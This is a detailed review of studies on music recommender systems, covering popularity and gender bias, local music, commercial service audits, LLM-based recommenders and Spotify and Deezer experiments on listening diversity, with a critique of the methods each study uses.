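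Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems*, used data on 19,972 Last.fm users and about 100,000 songs. They compared each user's listening history with a recommended list of the same length. For the typical user, the median popularity of the songs was 736% higher in the list than in the history under the VAE, and 317% higher under ALS, a form of matrix factorisation. It was 100% higher under SLIM, only 5% higher under the similarity-based ItemKNN, and 4% lower under BPR. SLIM and ItemKNN were the two most accurate algorithms, so accuracy did not require a large shift towards popular songs.

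SLIM favoured hits more than the VAE did in one study and far less in the other. One study recommended ten artists and counted listeners, while the other recommended long lists of songs and counted plays. An algorithm's popularity bias can therefore change from one dataset to the next.

### Women and men as listeners

*Investigating gender fairness of recommendation algorithms in the music domain* (Melchiorre, Rekabsaz and colleagues, 2021) compared accuracy for the 4,415 women and 15,557 men in the same sample. Its main measure, NDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the hidden songs appear near the top of the list. The table shows its accuracy scores beside the popularity changes that Lesota and colleagues calculated.

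| Algorithm | Accuracy, women | Accuracy, men | Change in median popularity, women | Change in median popularity, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIM | 0.315 | 0.378 | +87% | +104% |
| ItemKNN | 0.259 | 0.313 | +10% | +3% |
| ALS | 0.205 | 0.251 | +344% | +310% |
| VAE | 0.173 | 0.197 | +793% | +716% |
| BPR | 0.117 | 0.129 | +4% | −6% |
| Popularity chart | 0.049 | 0.045 | +1,257% | +859% |

Every personalised algorithm was less accurate for women than for men. All except SLIM also shifted women's recommendations further towards popular songs than men's. The popularity chart was slightly more accurate for women, which Melchiorre and colleagues attribute to women in the data playing slightly more popular songs.

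The researchers point out that the more accurate algorithms had larger gender gaps. This is partly because their scores were higher overall. As a proportion of the men's score, the gap was about 9% for BPR, 12% for the VAE, 17% for SLIM and ItemKNN, and 18% for ALS, so beyond a certain point greater accuracy did not widen the relative gap.

Melchiorre and colleagues also tested for a form of bias amplification. Women made up 22.1% of users, but under SLIM they received 19.2% of the accuracy score summed over all users. Their share of the score was lowest under ALS, at 18.8%, and closest to their share of users under BPR, at 20.4%. This is another way of expressing the accuracy gap, since the two shares would be equal if women and men had the same average score.

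To test whether the gap arose because the data included fewer women, the researchers duplicated women's histories in the training data until the two groups were the same size. The gap shrank only from 0.063 to 0.060 under SLIM and stayed at 0.054 under ItemKNN, but the copies added no new information about women's tastes. Women had also played fewer songs than men, 101 on average against 153, so the algorithms had less data about each woman. These results concern the gender of listeners, not of artists, whose exposure other researchers have tried to change by re-ranking.

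### Local and American music

Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, used a simulated feedback loop to study which countries' music gains from recommendation. They started with real data on 11,776 Last.fm users and about 100,000 songs, and followed the simulation method of Mansoury and colleagues. In each of 100 rounds, every user received ten new songs and added one to their history. The top song was about two and a half times as likely to be added as the tenth.

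Music from the user's own country made up 18% of the average original history. The table shows the relative change in each share between the original histories and the final recommendations, so a 39.7% fall takes local music from 18% to about 11%.

| Algorithm | Local music | US music |
|---|---|---|
| Popularity chart | −47.5% | +15.6% |
| NeuMF (neural network) | −39.7% | +17.0% |
| MultiVAE (a VAE) | −21.2% | +7.5% |
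| BPR | −6.6% | +3.5% |
| LightGCN (graph-based neural network) | −3.5% | +0.5% |
| ItemKNN | +0.4% | +4.8% |

The changes under LightGCN and the local change under ItemKNN were not statistically significant. Under NeuMF, the local share of users' histories fell by 67% in Japan, 49% in Russia and 35% in Finland, but by only 3% in the United States. Music from third countries, and not only American songs, often replaced local music.

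ItemKNN kept the average local share almost unchanged, but it changed individual users' mixes of countries more than any other personalised algorithm. Both can happen if, for example, one listener's local share rises from 10% to 30% while another's falls from 30% to 10%. ItemKNN was also the best at preserving the mix of popular and obscure songs in users' histories, so calibrating recommendations for popularity would not necessarily preserve the mix of countries.

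Another simulation found smaller and less uniform changes. In *The Importance of Cognitive Biases in the Recommendation Ecosystem* (2024), US users devoted 62.6% of their listening to American music, which made up 62.9% of their recommendations initially and 59.5% after 20 rounds. German, Brazilian and Russian users were at first recommended slightly more domestic music than they played. British and Canadian users were recommended less, but the domestic share of their recommendations rose during the simulation.

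Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, tested how much such findings depend on Last.fm data. They repeated a 2022 study by Lesota's group in which NeuMF recommended less local music than people played, while ItemKNN recommended more in most countries. They used new data from the streaming service Deezer, covering about 4 million plays by 30,000 people, split equally between France, Germany and Brazil.

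Training the algorithms on Last.fm data produced results similar to the original study's. On Deezer data, with the same settings and ten recommendations per person, both algorithms recommended more local music in all three countries than people played. Last.fm's users are also unusual. Its French users' most-played songs included old English-language tracks by Portishead and Radiohead, whereas French Deezer users favoured recent pop, rap and electronic music, much of it French. Local music's share of Brazilian listening was two and a half times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm.

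The choice of training data and the length of the recommendation list could also reverse the results. Training on one country's listeners instead of everyone's sometimes turned a bias against local music into a bias towards it, or the reverse. In one test, NeuMF recommended too little local music in lists of up to 45 songs and too much in lists of 50 or more.

Results also depend on how "local" is defined. Among plays with a country label, French music made up 50% of French users' plays when Matrosova and colleagues used the country where an artist is active, and 34% when they used the artist's country of origin. In Germany, NeuMF appeared biased against local music under the first definition and towards it under the second. At most 41% of Brazilian plays had a country label. Brazil still showed the strongest lean towards local music in almost every test on Deezer data, so some patterns held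 across these changes.

### What a listening log leaves out

A log records what people played after earlier recommendations had influenced them. The Deezer data, for example, mix organic and algorithmic plays. When researchers find that an algorithm recommends more local music than people play, they are therefore partly comparing it with Deezer's own recommender.

Most tests also count a recommendation as an error if the listener would have enjoyed the song but never came across it. Suppose a listener would enjoy two songs equally, but has a 50% chance of coming across the famous one and a 1% chance of coming across the obscure one. If she plays whatever she comes across, the famous song is 50 times as likely to be in her log and to count as a correct recommendation. The test therefore rewards algorithms for recommending hits, even when the listener would have enjoyed an obscure song just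 as much.

Systems that learn from voluntary ratings also learn from an unrepresentative sample of opinions. Chen and colleagues describe a survey by Marlin and colleagues that compared people's ratings of randomly selected items with their ratings of items they had selected themselves. People tended to choose items they liked, and they were more likely to rate items they found particularly good or bad.

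These tests don't capture how real listeners respond to recommendations. A listener might skip a string of hits, search for something else or come to like an unfamiliar style. Lesota and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated users could play only what the system recommended. These users also never replayed a song, although replaying is a large part of how people listen to music.

The Last.fm results may be hard to check because the LFM-2b dataset was withdrawn because of licensing problems. Matrosova and colleagues have published their Deezer data and code.

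### Identical inputs to commercial services

Some researchers have tested finished products by giving several services the same listening history and comparing their recommendations. The results reflect everything a company adds to the basic algorithm, such as editorial rules and re-ranking, but the test accounts are artificial and usually new.

*Exploring Popularity Bias* set up 12 simulated listeners on Spotify, Amazon Music and YouTube Music: four with niche tastes, four with middling tastes and four with mainstream ones. Each account followed ten artists taken from a real Last.fm user's favourites and played one song by each. The next day, the researchers collected ten new artists from the service's personalised mixes.

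They found no significant popularity bias. Using Spotify's own popularity scores, the lift was 0.00 on Spotify, −0.13 on Amazon Music and 0.06 on YouTube Music. Using popularity among the Last.fm users, it was negative on all three. The largest apparent increase in Spotify's score for niche listeners was on YouTube Music, from 52.8 to 58.0 out of 100, but with four accounts this could easily be chance.

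These figures are far below the lifts of 1.60 to 2.45 that the same researchers measured for algorithms trained on Last.fm data. Commercial services may correct for popularity or use information that the academic algorithms lack. However, the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the simulated profiles contained only ten favourite artists, who may be better known than the hundreds of others in a full listening history. A higher starting point would make the lift smaller. The test also did not measure what happens after months of use.

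Baracskay, Baracskay and colleagues (2022), in *The Diversity of Music Recommender Systems*, measured the variety of songs that five music services recommended. They made three playlists of 20 songs and played them on each service, using a separate account for each playlist where they could. One playlist contained only disco by five artists, one covered several kinds of rock, and one ranged from Liszt to Drake. They recorded the first 30 songs that each service suggested and calculated the average similarity between pairs of songs, so a higher score means less variety.

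| | Disco playlist | Liszt-to-Drake playlist |
|---|---|---|
| Input songs | 0.510 | 0.084 |
| Spotify's suggestions | 0.681 | 0.217 |
| Pandora's suggestions | 0.606 | 0.195 |
| Apple Music's suggestions | 0.448 | 0.101 |
| YouTube Music's suggestions | 0.446 | 0.092 |
| Last.fm's suggestions | 0.427 | 0.266 |

Spotify's suggestions were less varied than the input for all three playlists. For the disco playlist, three of the five services suggested songs more varied than the input. For the widest-ranging playlist, all five services suggested songs less varied than the input, though the difference was slight for YouTube Music and Apple Music.

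The similarity scores came from a model trained on Spotify playlists, which rates songs as similar if they tend to appear on the same playlists. If Spotify's recommender learns from the same patterns, its suggestions could score as more alike for that reason alone. Baracskay and colleagues also note that they used only one playlist at each level of variety, so a different disco playlist might have changed the order of the services.

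### Generative recommenders and language models

A generative recommender represents each item as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model represents text, and recommends an item by generating its tokens one at a time. Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined three leading systems of this kind in *Echoes in Filter Bubble*. The most popular fifth of items filled more than 97% of the systems' recommendation lists. In one system, LC-Rec, the rate of correct predictions was 45 times as high for popular items as for the rest. Enlarging its underlying language model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters did not remove the bias.

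Yin and colleagues trace the problem to training. Each example raises the probability of the correct token and lowers that of the alternatives. Tokens found mainly in rare items are seldom correct, so training mostly lowers their probability. The effect multiplies when a popular item and a rare one compete at several steps. If the model overestimates the probability of the popular item's token, relative to the rare item's, by a factor of 1.5 at each of three steps, it overestimates the popular item's relative probability by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4.

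The 97% figure shows extreme concentration, but it does not measure popularity lift. Measuring lift would require comparing the figure with the share of popular items in users' own histories, which may also be high.

People can also ask a general-purpose language model for recommendations. Researchers disagree about whether such models favour popular items more than older systems do. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), a commercially funded audit of AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars, found that popularity influenced the models' answers. It also cites Lichtenberg and colleagues (2024), who found that a language-model recommender had less popularity bias than classical collaborative filtering.

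Language models can also change their recommendations in response to personal details such as nationality. *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting* (2025) measured this effect in three sizes of Google's Gemma model, using music, films and colleges. For music and films, the 4-billion-parameter model's lists changed least. The 12-billion-parameter model was more sensitive, perhaps because it gave details such as "French" too much weight. Lists for different groups became more alike when the prompt included a clear preference, such as a liking for action films. A changed list may be better or worse, since some French listeners would welcome more French music, but others would get recommendations based on a stereotype instead of their own taste.

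Language models can also turn a person's listening history into a written description of their taste for a recommender to use. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) studies biases in these descriptions. Such biases matter because a recommender that relies on the description misses any tastes the description leaves out. For example, if the model describes someone who plays mostly indie rock and some Portuguese fado as an indie rock fan, the recommender has no reason to suggest fado.

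## What people play on streaming services: observational studies

Researchers can use logs from streaming services to compare the music people choose for themselves with the music that algorithms or staff choose for them. Unlike simulated listeners, real listeners decide how much to use recommendations, so it is hard to tell whether the recommendations changed their listening or whether different people use the service differently. Research on Spotify has linked recommendations with narrower listening, while research on its French competitor Deezer has linked them with less repetition and lesser-known artists.

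### Measuring how wide-ranging a listener is

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) uses the records of more than 100 million users, who played songs about 70 billion times in the first 28 days of July 2019. Most of the analysis covers paying subscribers, because the free version of Spotify restricts what people can choose.

To measure how similar any two songs are, the researchers used word2vec, an algorithm designed for language that learns to treat words as related if they appear in similar contexts. They trained it on more than 850 million playlists, mostly made by users, and it gave each song a vector of 40 numbers. Cosine similarity measures how closely the directions of two songs' vectors match. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

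The generalist-specialist score (GS) is the average cosine similarity between a listener's songs and their centroid, which is the average of the song vectors. If the listener plays song *j*, with vector *vⱼ*, a total of *wⱼ* times:

μ = Σ *wⱼvⱼ* / Σ *wⱼ*

GS = Σ *wⱼ* cos(*vⱼ*, μ) / Σ *wⱼ*

Specialists, whose songs are close together, score higher than generalists, so a lower score means more variety.

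The formula becomes simpler if every song vector has a length of one. The cosine similarity between a song and the centroid is then their inner product divided by the centroid's length, |μ|. Averaging the inner products over all plays gives the inner product of μ with itself, which is |μ|². So:

GS = |μ|² / |μ| = |μ|

The score is the length of the centroid, or average vector. Songs that point in different directions partly cancel out, so the score is higher when the songs point the same way. The square of the score is the average similarity between two plays picked at random from the listener's history.

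An earlier example compared a listener who divides her plays equally among metal, baroque, reggae and flamenco with one who divides them equally among four kinds of metal. Measured by entropy, their listening is equally varied. Suppose each style is one song. If the first listener's songs have no similarity to one another, two random plays are the same song a quarter of the time, with a similarity of 1, and otherwise have a similarity of 0. Her squared score is therefore 0.25, and her score is 0.5. If the metal fan's songs have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, her squared score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85, and her score is 0.92.

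Among Spotify's more active users, scores clustered around 0.5 and were fairly stable. The correlation between a subscriber's scores in consecutive months was 0.72, and for scores a year apart it was 0.56.

### Organic and programmed listening on Spotify

Anderson and colleagues scored how varied each subscriber's listening was, with separate scores for organic and programmed listening. Organic listening included searches, the subscriber's own collection and playlists made by other users. Programmed listening included personalised playlists such as Discover Weekly, playlists curated by Spotify's staff, and radio stations that an algorithm generates from a song. For the vast majority of subscribers, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening.

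This result does not isolate the effect of algorithms, because programmed listening also includes music chosen by human editors. *Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* (2021), a study of Deezer, calls this category "algorithmic/editorial".

Anderson and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Recommendations may push people towards less varied music, or people may turn to recommendations when they want more of the same and explore on their own at other times. For example, if a listener starts a radio station from a disco song before a party, her programmed listening that evening will be narrow because she wanted disco.

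The number of songs may also contribute to the gap. A person who plays only one song has a score of 1, and the score tends to fall as the number of songs rises. Suppose someone plays 100 songs organically and five from programmed playlists, once each, and the average similarity between two different songs is 0.25 in both sets. The organic score is 0.51 and the programmed score is 0.63, although neither set covers a wider range of music. In other parts of the paper, Anderson and colleagues controlled for how much people listened, but they don't report doing so in this comparison.

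They also divided subscribers into those whose listening became more varied between July 2018 and July 2019 and those whose listening became less varied, after adjusting for how much each person listened. The first group got more of its plays from organic sources, especially its own playlists, and fewer from every kind of programmed source. The researchers conclude that people broaden their listening by shifting away from recommendations. However, the published comparison covers only plays from July 2019, and the groups may already have differed a year earlier.

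The relationship also varied with age. Compared with listeners aged 18 to 24, those aged 45 and over had less varied organic listening and more varied programmed listening. Men and women hardly differed.

### Retention, subscription and a randomised test

Generalists were more likely than specialists to stay with Spotify. Among the least active subscribers in July 2018, the share of specialists who had left a year later was 30 percentage points above the average for all subscribers, while the share of generalists was only 5 points above it. Among highly active subscribers, the share who had left was 3 points above the average for specialists and 7 points below it for generalists.

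Generalists using the free version were also more likely to start paying. Among the most active free users, the share who subscribed within a year was 38 points above average for extreme generalists and 3 points above average for extreme specialists.

These findings suggest that a recommender could increase listening in the short term while weakening the varied listening habits associated with staying on the service. Anderson and colleagues raise this possibility but caution that variety may not be what keeps people there. Someone who loves music may explore widely and keep paying, whatever the recommender does.

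The paper also includes a week-long experiment with 540,000 users of the free version. It used seven playlists, one for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s. When a user opened one, an algorithm picked 70 to 100 songs from a pool of more than 400. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of three ranking methods: overall popularity, relevance (the similarity between a song and the user's past listening), or a neural network trained to predict whether the user would finish a song.

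| | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Plays, relevance compared with popularity | +10.0% | +25.7% |
| Skips, relevance compared with popularity | +4.7% | +2.9% |
| Plays, neural network compared with relevance | +1.8% | +1.3% |
| Skips, neural network compared with relevance | +0.9% | −9.8% |

Ranking by relevance increased plays for both groups, but more than twice as much for specialists. This makes sense, since similarity to past listening is a better guide to what people want when their tastes are concentrated in one area. The experiment measured plays and skips, not the variety of listening, so it does not show that recommendations make listening narrower.

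### Four kinds of Deezer listener

*Follow the guides* (Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues, 2021) distinguished algorithmic from editorial recommendations. It analysed listening throughout 2019 by 8,639 randomly chosen Deezer subscribers in France, a total of about 51 million plays of at least 30 seconds each.

Villermet and colleagues sorted subscribers into four groups by where their plays came from. The largest group, "very organic", contained 62% of subscribers, and its typical member chose 94% of plays unaided. Another 19% were mainly organic but typically got 23% of their plays from algorithms. In the algorithmic group (11% of subscribers), the typical member got 58% of plays from algorithms. In the editorial group (8%), the typical member got 38% of plays from staff-made playlists. Subscribers did not fall naturally into separate clusters, and the researchers treat the groups as convenient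 divisions, like income brackets.

Their first measure was dispersion, the number of different songs a person played divided by their total plays. It is 1 if the person never repeats a song and approaches 0 if they play the same few songs constantly. Among people who listened equally often, the very organic group had the lowest dispersion, meaning they repeated songs the most. The other three groups, which all made at least moderate use of recommendations, had roughly similar dispersion.

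Within each group, however, people repeated songs most in the mode they used most. Algorithmic users had lower dispersion in their algorithmic plays than in their editorial ones, and editorial users showed the reverse. Villermet and colleagues suggest that people return to familiar music in their preferred mode and explore in the others. Part of this pattern may simply reflect the number of plays. Someone who rotates through the same 50 songs has a dispersion of 1 after 50 plays and 0.1 after 500, so the mode a person uses most will tend to look more repetitive.

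The second measure was artist popularity. The researchers ranked artists by total plays and divided them into four tiers, each accounting for a quarter of all plays. The top tier contained just 73 artists and the bottom tier more than 160,000. Based on the published shares, about 16% of algorithmic plays went to the top tier, compared with about 26% of organic plays and roughly 30% of editorial plays. Algorithmic plays leaned towards less popular artists in all four groups of listeners, and editorial plays leaned towards more popular ones.

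This contrasts with the tests on recorded data, in which many algorithms recommended more popular music than people played. Deezer's recommender may correct for popularity, or people may find famous artists without its help. Either way, these results show that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can have opposite effects, so combining them, as the Spotify study did, can hide their differences.

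*Tracing Affordance and Item Adoption on Music Streaming Platforms* reports that Epps-Darling and colleagues found Spotify users' organic listening favoured male artists slightly more than Spotify's recommendations did. On that comparison, the recommendations came close to reproducing the imbalance but did not amplify it.

### Deezer and the radio

Villermet and colleagues also compared Deezer listeners with 39 French radio stations, including the 15 most popular national music stations. Radio is a useful baseline because many people would otherwise have listened to it. The table shows the four groups of listeners and five of the stations.

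| | Plays of the 73 top-tier artists | Plays of bottom-tier artists | Average dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic users | 17% | 27% | 0.39 |
| Editorial users | 29% | 19% | 0.41 |
| Organic users | 22% | 27% | 0.38 |
| Very organic users | 29% | 25% | 0.28 |
| FIP | 2% | 71% | 0.60 |
| Radio Meuh | 0% | 82% | 0.23 |
| RFM | 7% | 30% | 0.10 |
| Fun Radio | 18% | 8% | 0.04 |
| NRJ | 41% | 7% | 0.03 |

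Most stations repeated songs far more than Deezer's listeners did. Only FIP and France Musique, two publicly funded stations with wide-ranging programmes, had higher dispersion than all four groups. The artists that listeners played were close to the middle of the stations' range in popularity.

The dispersion figures exaggerate how repetitive radio is, because stations play far more music than any one person. A station that broadcasts 12 songs an hour makes about 105,000 plays a year, while the average subscriber in the study made about 5,900. To match a subscriber's dispersion of 0.39, the station would need about 41,000 different songs, compared with the subscriber's 2,300. The popularity comparison doesn't have this problem, but the researchers left out the roughly 17% of radio songs that did not appear in the Deezer listeners' data. This probably makes the more obscure stations look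 more mainstream than they are.

### More new artists from a narrower range

The Spotify and Deezer results can both be right because they measure different things. For example, a listener might play five unrelated songs (with a similarity of 0) four times each, then let an algorithm play 20 different songs from one broad style (with an average similarity of 0.6).

| | 20 organic plays | 20 algorithmic plays | More varied |
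|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | 0.25 | 1.00 | Algorithmic |
| Entropy of songs | 1.61 | 3.00 | Algorithmic |
| Generalist-specialist score | 0.45 | 0.79 | Organic |

By dispersion and entropy, the algorithm has broadened her listening. By the generalist-specialist score, it has narrowed it.

In *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption*, Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth (2025) studied the listening of about 50,000 Deezer users. They found that algorithms may introduce people to more new artists than they find unaided, but that those artists come from a narrower musical range. They compared plays within a listening session, between sessions, and between parts of the app that offer different amounts of algorithmic help. Their conclusion about algorithms and diversity could change markedly with the level of comparison and how they represented the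 music.

An algorithm may play ten similar songs in a row within a session, but if it plays soul one day and techno the next, the week as a whole can still be varied. Whether a listener minds will depend on whether she wants variety within an hour or over a longer period.

Neither kind of measure is clearly better. Dispersion, like entropy, ignores how similar the songs are. Measures based on song vectors account for this, but Villermet and colleagues doubt that they work well over long distances. Models of musical similarity are usually designed to identify close neighbours, so they may reliably show that two metal songs are alike but not whether metal or classical music is further from jazz. Also, when someone likes several unrelated genres, their centroid may be far from anything they play.

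People who explore more new music may still explore a narrower range of it. Research summarised by the music site Ludwig Van (2022) compared age groups rather than algorithms. Older listeners were more likely than younger ones to explore new content and replaced more of their music each week. Younger listeners explored less but across a more diverse range.

All these results concern what people play, whereas a filter bubble is a narrowing of what they are shown. Play logs leave out music that a service offered and the listener ignored. Shakespeare and Roth found that Deezer users chose less novelty than algorithms offered them.

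### Streaming compared with owning music

*Changing Their Tune* (Datta, Knox and Bronnenberg, 2018) examines what happens when people start using a streaming service. It draws on data from a service that recorded its members' listening across many platforms, including Spotify, iTunes and players for music files stored on a computer. The study compared 507 people who adopted Spotify during a 62-week period in 2014 and 2015 with similar people drawn from 1,471 who never adopted it.

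The researchers used difference in differences, which subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters over the same period. If adopters go from 40 artists a month to 60 while similar non-adopters go from 40 to 45, the estimated effect is 15 artists. The subtraction removes the effects of lasting differences between people, and of trends that affect everyone, such as a busy season for new albums.

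Six to twelve months after adopting a streaming service, people played 49% more music across all platforms. They also played more artists, songs and genres, and concentrated less on their favourites. These effects were larger at first. People discovered more new music and typically played each new song less often, but they played their best discoveries more. Those who had listened to little variety beforehand generally gained the most.

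This finding is compatible with Spotify's recommendations narrowing what people listen to, because Datta and colleagues measured the combined effect of price, catalogue and recommendations. On iTunes, people had to buy an unfamiliar song to try it, while a streaming subscriber can try another song at no extra cost. Price and catalogue could have widened listening by more than recommendations narrowed it.

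Their results also don't show whether listeners became more alike. *Streaming Services and the Homogenization of Music Consumption* (2020) compared pairs of people around the time they adopted Spotify and found that their listening became more similar. But larger repertoires overlap more by chance. If two people each pick 10 songs at random from a catalogue of 1,000, they will share 0.1 songs on average, compared with 2.5 if they each pick 50. The shared songs rise from about 0.5% to 2.6% of all the songs either person picked. After adjusting for larger repertoires, the working paper found that adopting Spotify made people's listening less similar.

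Later research from the Marketing Science Institute (MSI) puts more emphasis on promotion. *Platform-Guided Consumption Similarity* (Knox and Datta, 2023) examined whether Spotify makes people more alike by focusing their listening on artists it promotes. MSI's research summary *Does Music Streaming Favor the Mainstream?* reports that streaming algorithms appear to make listeners more alike and to favour promoted artists, while aggregate diversity stays largely unchanged. Artists the service doesn't promote may not benefit from that stability.

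### Streaming users in a French survey

*Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* (Coavoux and Aussant, 2025) used a 2018 French survey to compare people who use streaming platforms with people who don't. The music sample contained 1,953 streaming users and 6,015 non-users. Streaming users were much younger, at 40 years old on average compared with 54 for non-users, and more likely to have a graduate degree (21% compared with 8%).

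The researchers therefore used matching, selecting non-users who resembled the streaming users as closely as possible. They matched people on six sets of characteristics, including education, parents' occupations, use of digital technology, and cultural activities in childhood. They even matched on the number of musical genres that respondents and their parents listened to when the respondents were 12.

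After matching, streaming users still had more varied tastes than non-users in music, films and television series. The preprint abstract of *Streaming Platforms, Filter Bubbles, and Cultural Inequalities* puts the difference at 0.2 genres for music, 0.6 for films and 1.2 for television series (0.1, 0.2 and 0.46 standard deviations). The effect for music is small. In a supplement, Coavoux and Aussant report that the difference in the number of musical genres people liked became statistically significant when they stopped matching on digital habits.

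Coavoux and Aussant also conclude that streaming widens the gap in variety between social classes. Unequal use can contribute to this. The sample figures imply that about 46% of people with graduate degrees streamed music, compared with about 13% of those who had not finished high school. If streaming added 0.2 genres for every user, this difference would widen the gap between the two groups by only about 0.07 genres. For television series, the same calculation gives about 0.4 genres. Streaming could therefore broaden everyone's cultural tastes and still increase inequality in them, but for music the increase would be slight.

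The sociologist Philippe Coulangeon told CNRS Le Journal's *Les algorithmes nous poussent-ils à écouter toujours le même style de musique ?* that self-reported data have recurring reliability problems because people adjust their answers. Surveys that count genres also cannot detect narrowing within a genre. For example, someone who hears the same ten rap songs every week and someone who follows hundreds of rappers would both report one genre.

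### Who uses recommendations, and when

None of these researchers decided who would use recommendations or streaming. People selected themselves, and their reasons for doing so may also affect how varied their listening is. The difference between users and non-users therefore has two parts:

observed difference = effect on users + difference that would exist anyway

People who rely on recommendations may differ from people who avoid them in ways that recommendations didn't cause. Suppose the first group plays 12 genres a month and the second plays 8, but the first group would have played 13 without recommendations. The groups would then have differed by 5 genres anyway, and recommendations removed one genre, although the comparison suggests they added 4. The same problem can make a harmless recommender appear to narrow listening, if people with narrow tastes use it more.

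Studies disagree about whether guided listening goes with more or less diversity, and self-selection may help explain why. Orange's *Music recommendation algorithms* describes a study by the sociologists Beuscart, Coavoux and Maillard of 4,000 randomly selected users of a streaming service. Villermet and colleagues cite the study as evidence that guided listening goes with greater diversity, the opposite of the Spotify finding. If adventurous people use recommendations heavily on one service and lightly on another, the correlations can have opposite signs even if the recommenders have identical effects.

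Some relevant characteristics, such as age and location, are easy to measure. Lee, Jacoby and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of cultural diversity in urban populations*, calculated generalist-specialist scores for a sample of 2.5 million Deezer users in France, Brazil and Germany. Listening was broader in more populous areas, and it widened with age until people's late twenties, then gradually narrowed. Unless a comparison accounts for age and location, a difference that seems to come from recommendations may therefore come from who uses them.

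*Familiarizing with Music* (2025) combined the listening histories of Deezer users with a survey that asked whether unfamiliar styles intrigued them. Most listening logs contain no such answers, so researchers who use them cannot match people on self-reported curiosity.

Comparing the same person's organic and programmed listening, as Anderson and colleagues did, removes differences between people but not between occasions. Someone who starts a disco station for a party may spend the next morning searching for new jazz. Changes in people's circumstances can also mislead researchers who follow them over months. Kim, Askin and Evans (2024), in *Disrupted routines anticipate musical exploration*, found that people's listening became more diverse when they visited new places and during COVID-19 lockdowns. If someone moves to a new city, starts searching for local bands and stops using automatic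 playlists, her listening will broaden as her use of recommendations falls, although the move caused both. Similarly, some people in Datta and colleagues' study may have joined Spotify because they had just become more interested in music.

The organic baseline is also imperfect, because recommendations influence what people later choose for themselves. If a listener saves songs in several new styles from Discover Weekly, her organic listening becomes more varied, which makes the recommendations look less varied by comparison. Comparing the two on the same service therefore cannot show what she would have played without the recommender. Randomised experiments, such as the one on Spotify podcasts by Holtz and colleagues, come closer to showing this because they assign personalised recommendations at random.

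## Randomised experiments on streaming, shopping and news sites

Random assignment removes the problem of self-selection. If a service chooses at random who gets personalised recommendations, curious and incurious people should be equally common in both groups, so any later difference between the groups comes from the recommendations or from chance. The results depend heavily on what the comparison group saw, which varied between experiments: a popularity list, recommendations from an older algorithm, a human editor's choices or no recommendations at all.

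### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Holtz and colleagues analysed an experiment on 852,937 paying Spotify subscribers in 17 countries, which ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019. None of them had ever streamed or followed a podcast on Spotify. They all had a shelf of ten podcasts, called "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the Home screen. For 405,401 subscribers, the neural network described earlier picked the ten using each person's music history and demographic details. The other 447,536 saw the ten podcasts most popular among users of the same gender, age group and country.

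Personalisation raised the share of people who streamed at least one podcast from 4.8% to 6.5% and streams per user by 28.90%. The researchers estimate that all of this growth came from people who would not otherwise have tried a podcast. The effect of personalisation on diversity depends on how diversity is measured.

| | Popular podcasts | Personalised podcasts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category entropy, people who streamed | 0.620 | 0.549 | −11.51% |
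| Category entropy, all users | 0.047 | 0.057 | +21.16% |
| Differences between users' category mixes | 0.710 | 0.753 | +5.96% |
| Gini coefficient of streams, top 1,000 podcasts | 0.692 | 0.642 | −7.2% |

Among people who streamed, each person listened to a narrower mix of categories, but listeners differed more from one another and less popular podcasts got a larger share of streams. Fleder and Hosanagar modelled the reverse pattern, in which each person's choices broaden while overall consumption concentrates on popular items. Much of the increased difference between listeners is due to the comparison group, in which everyone of the same gender, age group and country saw the same ten podcasts. Almost any personalised list would have made people less alike than that.

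The experiment also affected listening in parts of the app that it did not change. Entropy was 17.70% lower for streams that began on the Home screen and 3.31% lower for streams that began elsewhere, such as in Search. Holtz and colleagues take this as evidence that recommendations can change what people seek out. A simpler possible explanation is that some people found a podcast on the Home screen and later returned to it through their library.

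After the experiment, the differences between the groups quickly shrank, and some disappeared. The researchers conclude that people went back to their usual habits, so a company can correct any unwanted effects of personalisation. However, Spotify removed the shelf when the experiment ended and brought back the personalised version for everyone in late May. From then on, both groups got the same kind of recommendations, so the gap would probably have narrowed even if personalisation had changed people's habits. Only the first few weeks after the experiment show how people behaved without the shelf.

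The shelf also disappeared as soon as a user streamed or followed any podcast, and its contents never changed during the experiment. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a personalised introduction to podcasts, not the effect of a system that keeps learning from a person's plays.

### Why comparing only listeners is a problem

Average entropy across all users rose partly because fewer people streamed nothing, which scores zero. Comparing only people who streamed avoids this, but the listeners in the two groups may then be different kinds of people.

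Out of every 1,000 users, 48 streamed a podcast in the comparison group and 65 did in the personalised group. If personalisation put nobody off, those 65 include 48 who would have listened anyway and 17 newcomers. Suppose the 48 have an average entropy of 0.620 whichever list they see, while the newcomers, who may be sampling a single show, average 0.35. The average for all 65 is then:

(48 × 0.620 + 17 × 0.35) / 65 = 0.549

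That matches the experimental result, although nobody's listening has narrowed.

Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not causal, so they used principal stratification to estimate the effect on people who would have listened under either list. Because they could not identify exactly who these people were in the personalised group, they estimated each person's probability of being one from their age, gender and length of time on Spotify, and weighted the data accordingly. The estimated fall in entropy was 11.29%, almost the same as before.

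This agreement is weak reassurance because the method assumes the point in doubt, that newcomers and other listeners who match on those three characteristics have the same expected entropy. The characteristics also explain less than 1% of the variation in who streamed a podcast, so weighting by them was unlikely to change the result much. The true effect on people who would have listened anyway could be smaller.

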